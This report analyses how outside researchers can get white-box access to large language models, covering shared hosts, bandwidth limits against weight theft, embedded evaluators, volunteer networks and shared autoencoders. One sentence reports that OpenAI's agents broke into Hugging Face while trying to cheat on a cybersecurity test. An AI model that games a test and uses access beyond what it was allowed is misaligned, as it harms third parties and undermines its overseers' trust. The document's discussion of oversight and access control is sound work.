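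Hosting gives researchers access they wouldn't have had if the developer would otherwise have kept the model closed, but if the developer would have released the weights, researchers lose the chance to make private copies, and with it much of their independence. The argument for hosting is therefore much better as a reason to open up closed models than as a reason to stop releasing weights.

### How slowly would data have to leave the host?

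To protect closed weights, Bau suggests contracts that forbid copying and a limit on how much data leaves the host. He wants theft to take all users' combined bandwidth for "many months or years", so that a watchful host would notice. If the weights take up *W* bytes and copying them should take at least *T* seconds, the total outflow *B* can be at most

*B* = *W* / *T*

Suppose Llama 3.1 405B were closed and its host wanted copying the weights to take six months. The host would have to limit downloads to about 51 KB per second for all users together (810 GB over 15.8 million seconds), or 4.4 GB a day. If 100 labs shared this equally, each could download about 44 MB a day.

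| Download | Size | At the full 51 KB/s | At one lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from one layer, a million tokens | 33 GB | 7 days | 2 years |
| A sparse autoencoder with 4.3 billion weights | 8.6 GB | 2 days | 6 months |
| All output scores from the patching sweep | 7 GB | 1.6 days | 5 months |
| The refusal direction | 33 KB | 0.6 seconds | 1 minute |
| The gap *d* for each of 1,900 patching runs | 4 KB | Under 0.1 seconds | 7 seconds |

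The limit makes some experiments impractical but barely affects others. It rises with model size because larger models have more data to steal. For a closed model the size of Mistral Large 4, at 2,100 GB, the limit would be 133 KB per second.

Six months is optimistic, though, because a thief might accept a less precise copy. Rounded to 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 200 GB, which would take six and a half weeks to leave the host. To extend that to six months, the host would have to limit the outflow to 13 KB per second.

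The host could instead give every user a separate limit of 51 KB per second. Each lab could then download its 33 GB in a week, but 100 accounts used together could copy the full weights in under two days. Separate limits would be safe only if the host knew that the accounts belonged to different people who weren't working together. A host that gives a key to anyone who registers, as NDIF does, doesn't know this.

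A limit on outflow also doesn't stop users from downloading harmful text, which takes up very little space. At about four bytes per token, 51 KB per second is enough for nearly 13,000 tokens per second. A user who has switched off a model's refusals can therefore download as many dangerous answers as the host can produce. Bucknall and Trager also mention model imitation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better one's outputs. To guard against both risks, the host has to control who uses the model and for what.

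### What researchers give up

Security and research conflict much less if the host returns only computed summaries. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that researchers could map which parts of a model matter without seeing the exact numbers inside it. The patching sweep does this, since its result is a grid of 1,900 restored shares. Another interviewee objected that such access would still reveal a lot about the architecture. This is true of NNsight, because the library builds its empty copy of the model from a description of every layer, and a developer of closed models may consider that description a trade secret.

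Summaries make exploratory work harder, and other labs can't reanalyse activations that never left the server. Researchers could still export small samples of activations, since all the activations between layers for one 15-token prompt come to about 62 MB, which is a day and a half of one lab's share.

Researchers lose less freedom if the host limits only the amount of data they export and not its content. Labs can then compute whatever they like, but the host can't tell from size alone what they are exporting. A vector of 16,384 numbers might be an average over harmless prompts or one column of a weight matrix. A stricter host would allow only approved types of summary or review the code first, so a lab with a new method would have to wait for permission to try it. Limiting only the amount, with a larger allowance for vetted labs, seems better because researchers can still choose their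 own methods.

### One target instead of many

Keeping the weights with one host leaves fewer places they can leak from. Suppose each organisation that holds a closed model's weights has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year. If 20 labs hold copies, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), compared with 1% for a single host.

However, developers of closed models don't normally give copies to 20 labs. Without an outside host, the weights would realistically stay with the developer, so a host adds a second place from which they can leak. A host that holds several developers' models is also worth more effort to an attacker than any one lab, so the 1% is probably too low for it, and a single breach could expose all the models at once.

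The host also holds many labs' unpublished code, prompts and results, which makes it a target even if all its models are open-weight. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a central service for AI researchers, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Bucknall and Trager warn that deeper access gives attackers more ways in. If a host runs researchers' Python code, much of its security depends on how well it isolates that code from the weights.

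The developer could avoid a second copy by running the white-box service itself. That arrangement is probably the safest against theft but the worst for independence, because the developer would control research that might embarrass it. Shevlane discusses the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He replies that governments could require developers to let outside researchers run interpretability tests, or that a central body (a sort of "GitHub for structured access") could make the decisions for many models, but the objection holds unless some such rule exists.

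### What outside evaluators could see by late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work within the company. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic said they would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

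The promises also covered publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict control over publications in early October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

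OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | Subject | Announced access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some staff |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Outputs from checkpoints, records of training and tests |
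| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved models, documents and researchers |

Of the four groups, only Goodfire has the announced task of analysing model internals. The Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* reports that Goodfire's researchers will also receive internal signals from training. This is white-box access to a closed model. However, the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire plans to publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The other three may also get white-box access, since OpenAI lists checkpoints and source code among the resources it can share, but their published tasks don't depend on it. METR's announced access to checkpoints, for instance, is black-box.

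Even so, these assessors see far more than the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A shared host of finished models could not have caught them either. An evaluator inside the company can study training and internal use better than any number of labs with remote access.

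But the access is narrower than an employee's. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts these terms with METR's own standard, under which evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

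Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but in September it was still working out what evaluators could access. In November, under a separate agreement, METR published a review of Anthropic's pace of development. Anthropic provided internal data for the review, such as benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with its researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, who admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

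These arrangements differ from access open to any qualified lab. The lab with the refusal experiment can register on NDIF, choose its own question and start. At OpenAI or Anthropic, the company would have to select it as an assessor and agree on the scope, and a second lab would need its own agreement to repeat the experiment. Apollo does have the right to explain publicly what it could not assess, and OpenAI may not demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms help readers judge the reports, but readers still can't test the results.

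Several proposals would open access more widely. Shevlane suggested giving researchers logins with deeper access than customers get, and Bucknall and Trager proposed that a board independent of the company's own research decide on each application. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) likewise recommends an access programme with an independent mediator. The September commitments, as reported, include nothing similar. A developer could begin with a small trial on its own servers, in which an outside board admits ten labs and each can download up to 44 MB a day. Any of the labs could extract a refusal direction in an afternoon, but all ten together would need about five years to copy 810 GB of weights.

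## What lies between one central host and a copy for every lab?

Labs have options between sending everything to one central host and keeping a full copy of every model they study. Several hosts can run the same software, or volunteers can each hold part of a model. Labs can also publish their results so that fewer people need to run the model, or use both private and hosted copies in one project.

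### Several compatible hosts

Because NDIF's server software is open source, other institutions can set up compatible hosts. One such host, the European pilot eDIF, ran at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences from 12 May to 25 June 2025 as part of a master's programme. Its team followed NDIF's installation guide and used a server with eight 48 GB RTX A6000 GPUs. According to *eDIF*, 29 researchers applied and the team admitted 16 from seven countries, choosing people with interpretability experience whose experiments would fit on the hardware.

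Usage grew slowly, then passed 700 requests on the busiest day, in late June. Most requests succeeded, although models sometimes froze, and some crashed when their weights were spread over several GPUs. At 2.4 seconds each, 700 requests take less than half an hour of computation. By comparison, a single patching sweep on Llama 3.1 405B has 1,900 runs. The pilot is good evidence that a small university can install and operate a host, but it provides little evidence of how the host would perform with many users at once.

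Much of the server's memory went unused because two models could not share a GPU.

| Model | GPUs reserved | Memory reserved | Weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 48 GB | 0.25 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 96 GB | 16 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 5 | 240 GB | 141 GB |

At 16 bits, the weights fill about 41% of the 384 GB. The experiments need some of the rest, but GPT-2 needs very little, and no other model could use the spare memory on its card. The team also had to find the right number of GPUs for each model by trial and error.

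Some users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations. They asked for ready-made functions that would run several steps on the server, such as selecting the strongest activations and then training a probe on them. NNsight already lets researchers write many such steps themselves, so better examples of how to do this might have shortened some downloads as much as a faster connection would have.

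About half of the users who gave feedback estimated that eDIF saved them 10–30% of their time. A third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. These shares would fit six respondents split three, two and one, and the eDIF team calls the response low. Nobody measured how long the work would have taken without eDIF, and people who liked the platform were probably more likely to answer. The estimates are encouraging, but we can't infer from them how much time a typical user would save.

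The pilot also tried a much larger machine. Friedrich-Alexander University (FAU) in Erlangen lent the team eight AMD GPUs with 192 GB each, enough in total for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits. Moving the software from Nvidia to AMD chips took fairly small changes, but the cluster's rules were a bigger obstacle. NDIF packages its software in Docker containers, which need administrator rights that cluster users don't have, so the team had to rebuild the core parts with another tool. The cluster also assigns GPUs for a limited time. A host is meant to keep a model ready, but on such a cluster it has to shut down when its time runs out, wait for new GPUs and load the model again.

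FAU's computing centre later ran into the same problem with its own service, which launched in October 2025 and answers researchers' prompts with text (NHR@FAU, 2026). The service receives up to a million requests a day. Most of the centre's GPUs come from grants that don't allow it to reserve them permanently for such a service, and ordinary jobs already keep them fully occupied. Some requests took up to 45 minutes. In June 2026 the centre began to limit usage and removed many of its large models.

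NHR@FAU kept the service going partly with six GPUs that research groups in Hof and Würzburg had bought and agreed to share. Lending is a compromise that gives a group with two GPUs access to models it could never load itself. But the sponsoring institutions also increased their own use, and the centre acknowledged that its cuts hit researchers at poorer institutions hard. One user consumed more than 15% of all tokens in four weeks. The centre decided against charging users because students would lose access and billing would need extra staff. For the same reasons, a white-box host on a university cluster would probably need its own GPUs and a long-term budget.

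It is unclear whether eDIF's GPU server still accepts outside experiments. After the pilot, the team said it would keep the server open to selected users, and it was negotiating for access to H200 GPUs at Heilbronn University. The work made public since then is mostly about tools for people who don't program. AI and Robot Law Research Centre's *Research project* (2026), a University of Würzburg notice, invites people without technical knowledge to test a prototype built with eDIF. Ansbach University of Applied Sciences' *No-Code/Low-Code Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Models* describes a federally funded project with Heilbronn and Northeastern, the home of NDIF, that will run from 2027 to 2030. Two of the project's members worked on eDIF, but its five goals don't include running GPUs for outside researchers.

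A second host protects labs against the loss of the first only if it offers the same models. eDIF's two larger models were versions of Llama that DeepSeek had retrained. Code written for Llama 3.1 70B on NDIF should run on eDIF's 70B model because the layers have the same structure, but the weights differ, so a lab could not use eDIF's model to confirm a result from NDIF. Two hosts with limited money therefore have to choose between backing each other up and offering a wider range of models. If they back each other up, they pay twice to keep each model loaded, and each copy needs enough users of its own to be cheaper than renting.

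### Splitting a model among volunteers

Petals divides a model's layers among many people's computers, much as BitTorrent divides a file, so no one needs a large server. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers of about 1.7 GB each at 16 bits. A volunteer with a 24 GB gaming card could hold ten layers, so eight volunteers could hold the whole model. The user's computer turns the prompt into vectors and sends them through the volunteers' layers in order. It then receives the final vectors and converts them into probabilities for the next token.

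Petals lets people use very large models from modest machines. In a January 2023 note titled *Petals*, Willison reports running the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM from a free online notebook after downloading 8 GB of its 352 GB. However, Petals gives a top speed of only six tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and four for the 180-billion-parameter Falcon.

Interventions are slower still because the researcher's code has to stay on the researcher's computer. Petals promises volunteers that nobody else can run custom code on their machines, a sensible rule for a network of strangers. When a researcher patches an activation after layer 5, the volunteer hosting that layer sends the activations to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them on to whoever hosts layer 6.

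For 32 prompts of 15 tokens each, the activations between two layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model take up about 7.9 MB. Sending them to the researcher and back takes a quarter of a second at 60 MB per second, but nearly 13 seconds on a 10-megabit home connection. Over a sweep of 1,200 runs, the home connection adds about four hours. The researcher could reuse the downloaded activations for all 15 positions in a layer, but would still spend two hours uploading the edited versions. A host that runs the code next to the model only has to send back the 1,200 results.

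Petals also returns only the values passed between layers. The experiment that changed "truth" to "lie" sets the values of neurons inside a layer, so to repeat it with Petals, a researcher would have to run that layer on their own machine with modified code.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared Petals with NDIF by running a private instance of each on a server with one A6000 GPU. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference. NDIF was significantly faster at activation patching because it calculated the patching metric on the server and returned only that. The paper gives the times only in a chart, without numbers. NDIF's own team ran the test, but the result is what we would expect from the two designs. Using a single server also avoided the delays between volunteers' machines, which are Petals' main handicap, so Petals would probably have done worse on a real network.

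Labs that trust each other could still set up a private network, which Petals recommends for sensitive data. Five labs with four 48 GB GPUs each would have 960 GB in total, enough to hold the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. However, the model works only while every layer is available. If each lab holds a fifth of the model and is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are online together only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If two labs hold each fifth, the full model is available nearly 99% of the time, but the labs need enough GPUs for two full copies.

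Petals now looks largely dormant. GitHub records collected by Ecosyste.ms show that its last release was in September 2023 and its last code change was in September 2024. The maintainers accepted no outside changes in the year to October 2025, although they haven't formally closed the project. The public network may still be running, but a lab would be unwise to plan new research around it.

Mesh LLM, a newer project, gives each computer the shared parts of a mixture-of-experts model and some of its experts, so that the computers don't have to exchange data during a run. This is a clever design for a chatbot, but it makes interpretability research harder. If a computer lacks an expert that the full model would have used, it has to calculate something else, so the researcher is studying a slightly different model on each machine.

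### Sharing results instead of runs

Some questions don't require a new run of the model, because another lab has already done the expensive part. A sparse autoencoder is a good example. In its simplest form, it turns an activation vector *h* into a longer list of features *f*, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs the vector from them:

*f* = max(0, *W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

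Training an autoencoder sets the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the constants *b*₁ and *b*₂. For one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, training would take three days on eight H200s and cost about $3,400 at the AWS price, but the finished autoencoder fits on an ordinary GPU. If 20 labs want the same autoencoder, training it once and publishing it saves about $65,000 compared with each lab training its own.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a public collection of such autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. The Neuronpedia website lets people look up features from Gemma Scope and other collections and read the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Several eDIF users asked for something similar. Labs can also publish the activations so others can train their own probes on them.

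| Question | What the researcher needs | New run of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Which stored texts activate this feature? | A hosted explorer | No |
| Does this feature point in the same direction as a known refusal direction? | The autoencoder's weights and the direction | No |
| Can a simple classifier tell true sentences from false ones? | Stored activations and labels | No |
| Which features does my own prompt activate? | The model up to that layer | Yes |
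| Does the answer change if I switch the feature off? | The model from that layer onwards | Yes |

A hosted explorer can also offer the last two, but only if it runs the model on its own servers, which makes it a shared host with a fixed set of experiments. NDIF's Workbench is somewhere between such a site and full access through NNsight.

The last row gives the most important limit, because it covers tests of cause and effect. A feature may be active whenever the model refuses a request and still play no part in the refusal. Stored data can suggest that the feature matters, but researchers have to intervene on it during a run to find out whether it does.

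For late layers, though, a lab can patch activations with only part of the model. If it has the activations that leave layer 120 of Llama 3.1 405B for both prompts about Mary and John, it can patch them and run only the last six layers and the output step. Those weights take up about 42 GB, compared with 810 GB for the whole model, so they fit on one 48 GB card. The method saves less memory in the middle of the network, where patching at layer 63 requires half the model.

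Labs that use published artefacts also inherit the choices and mistakes of whoever made them. An autoencoder trained mostly on English text may have poor features for Swahili, and it loses the information in the difference between *h* and *ĥ*. The largest model Gemma Scope covers has 27 billion parameters and takes up 54 GB, so a lab with one 80 GB GPU could run it itself. So far, such a collection helps labs more by saving them the work of training autoencoders than by giving them access to the very largest models.

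### Using different copies at different stages

A single project can use both private and shared copies. The lab with the patching experiment could write and debug its code on a private copy of Llama 3.1 8B, run the full sweep on the 405B model through NDIF, and repeat a sample of the runs on a rented server to check the host's results. The code hardly changes between these stages.

The lab saves money mainly during development. A sweep on the 8B model needs only 480 runs, which take less than three minutes on an H100, so the researcher can make and fix many mistakes in an afternoon. If the lab did all its work on the 405B model over nine four-hour sessions, it would pay $1,700 at an hourly AWS rate, or $10,300 if it had to reserve whole days. With the mixed approach, it pays about $1,150 to rent the large server for one day.

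However, running an experiment on the small model is a better check of whether the code works than of whether the idea holds for the large model. The 405B model has almost four times as many layers and may solve the task in another way. Some technical faults also appear only at full size. eDIF's crashes, for example, happened when the weights were spread over several GPUs, and the 8B model normally runs on one. The lab should send a few trial runs to the large model before submitting the whole sweep.

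No controlled study has examined mixed use, but some researchers already seem to work this way. eDIF's users mostly chose GPT-2 and the 8B model and only occasionally used the 70B one. They may have been developing on small models, or they may equally have chosen models they already knew. One user of the service at NHR@FAU runs local chatbots and uses the shared service for extra capacity and more capable models. Another doubted that a central service is worthwhile for models of up to 40 or 50 billion parameters, since groups can run those themselves on reasonable hardware. These comments come from heavy users whom the centre chose to quote, so they don't show how common the practice is.

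Mixed use gives a lab more independence than relying on the host alone, but someone has to keep the software consistent in three places. For a project with a single small experiment, this may take more effort than it saves.

### Which arrangement fits whom?

A student might have a laptop, no GPUs and five months to write a thesis on how Llama 3.1 70B keeps track of names. The student could look through a hosted explorer to find a good question and then use NDIF, which is free and already has the model loaded. If NDIF began to enforce its rule about US affiliation, a student in Germany without an American collaborator might instead ask to join eDIF, or rent one H100 for about $100 a month and study the 8B model. In any case, it would be wise to get the experiment working on the smaller model, because a shared host may be full or withdraw a model before the thesis is due. When NHR@FAU withdrew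 its large models, it expected students to be among the users who would suffer.

A lab that wants sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3.1 405B needs a private copy. With the model loaded, a server with eight H200s has room to train about four autoencoders at a time. Covering all 126 layers takes 32 passes through a billion tokens, and each pass lasts at least three days. That adds up to more than three months and $110,000 at the AWS price. The lab can't avoid the repeated passes by saving all the activations, because they would fill about 4,100 TB. This job gains almost nothing from sharing, so the lab should apply for time on a public cluster.

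That plan would change if somebody had already published good autoencoders for the model. Before applying, the lab should test any existing ones on its own texts and check whether its question concerns all 126 layers. If it needs only one layer, it could rent a server for three days. Afterwards, it could offer its autoencoders to NDIF, where other labs could use them without repeating the work.

The best option for a group that audits a developer depends on whether the weights are public. If they are, the group should run a private copy on a server from a company with no stake in the result. Two weeks would cost about $16,000 at the AWS price. The group should also send some of the same prompts to the developer's own service, which may use a newer version or extra filters, so a flaw in the downloaded weights might not affect the public.

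If the weights are secret, the group has to work on the developer's servers. It should agree with the developer on its right to publish before it starts, and keep its own copy of every result. It could also give a third party a sealed plan that lists its tests and the results that would count as a failure, which would make it harder for either side to redefine failure afterwards. If the developer agrees to place the weights with a neutral host, the group should run its tests there instead, as long as the developer can't see the experiments or decide who gets access.
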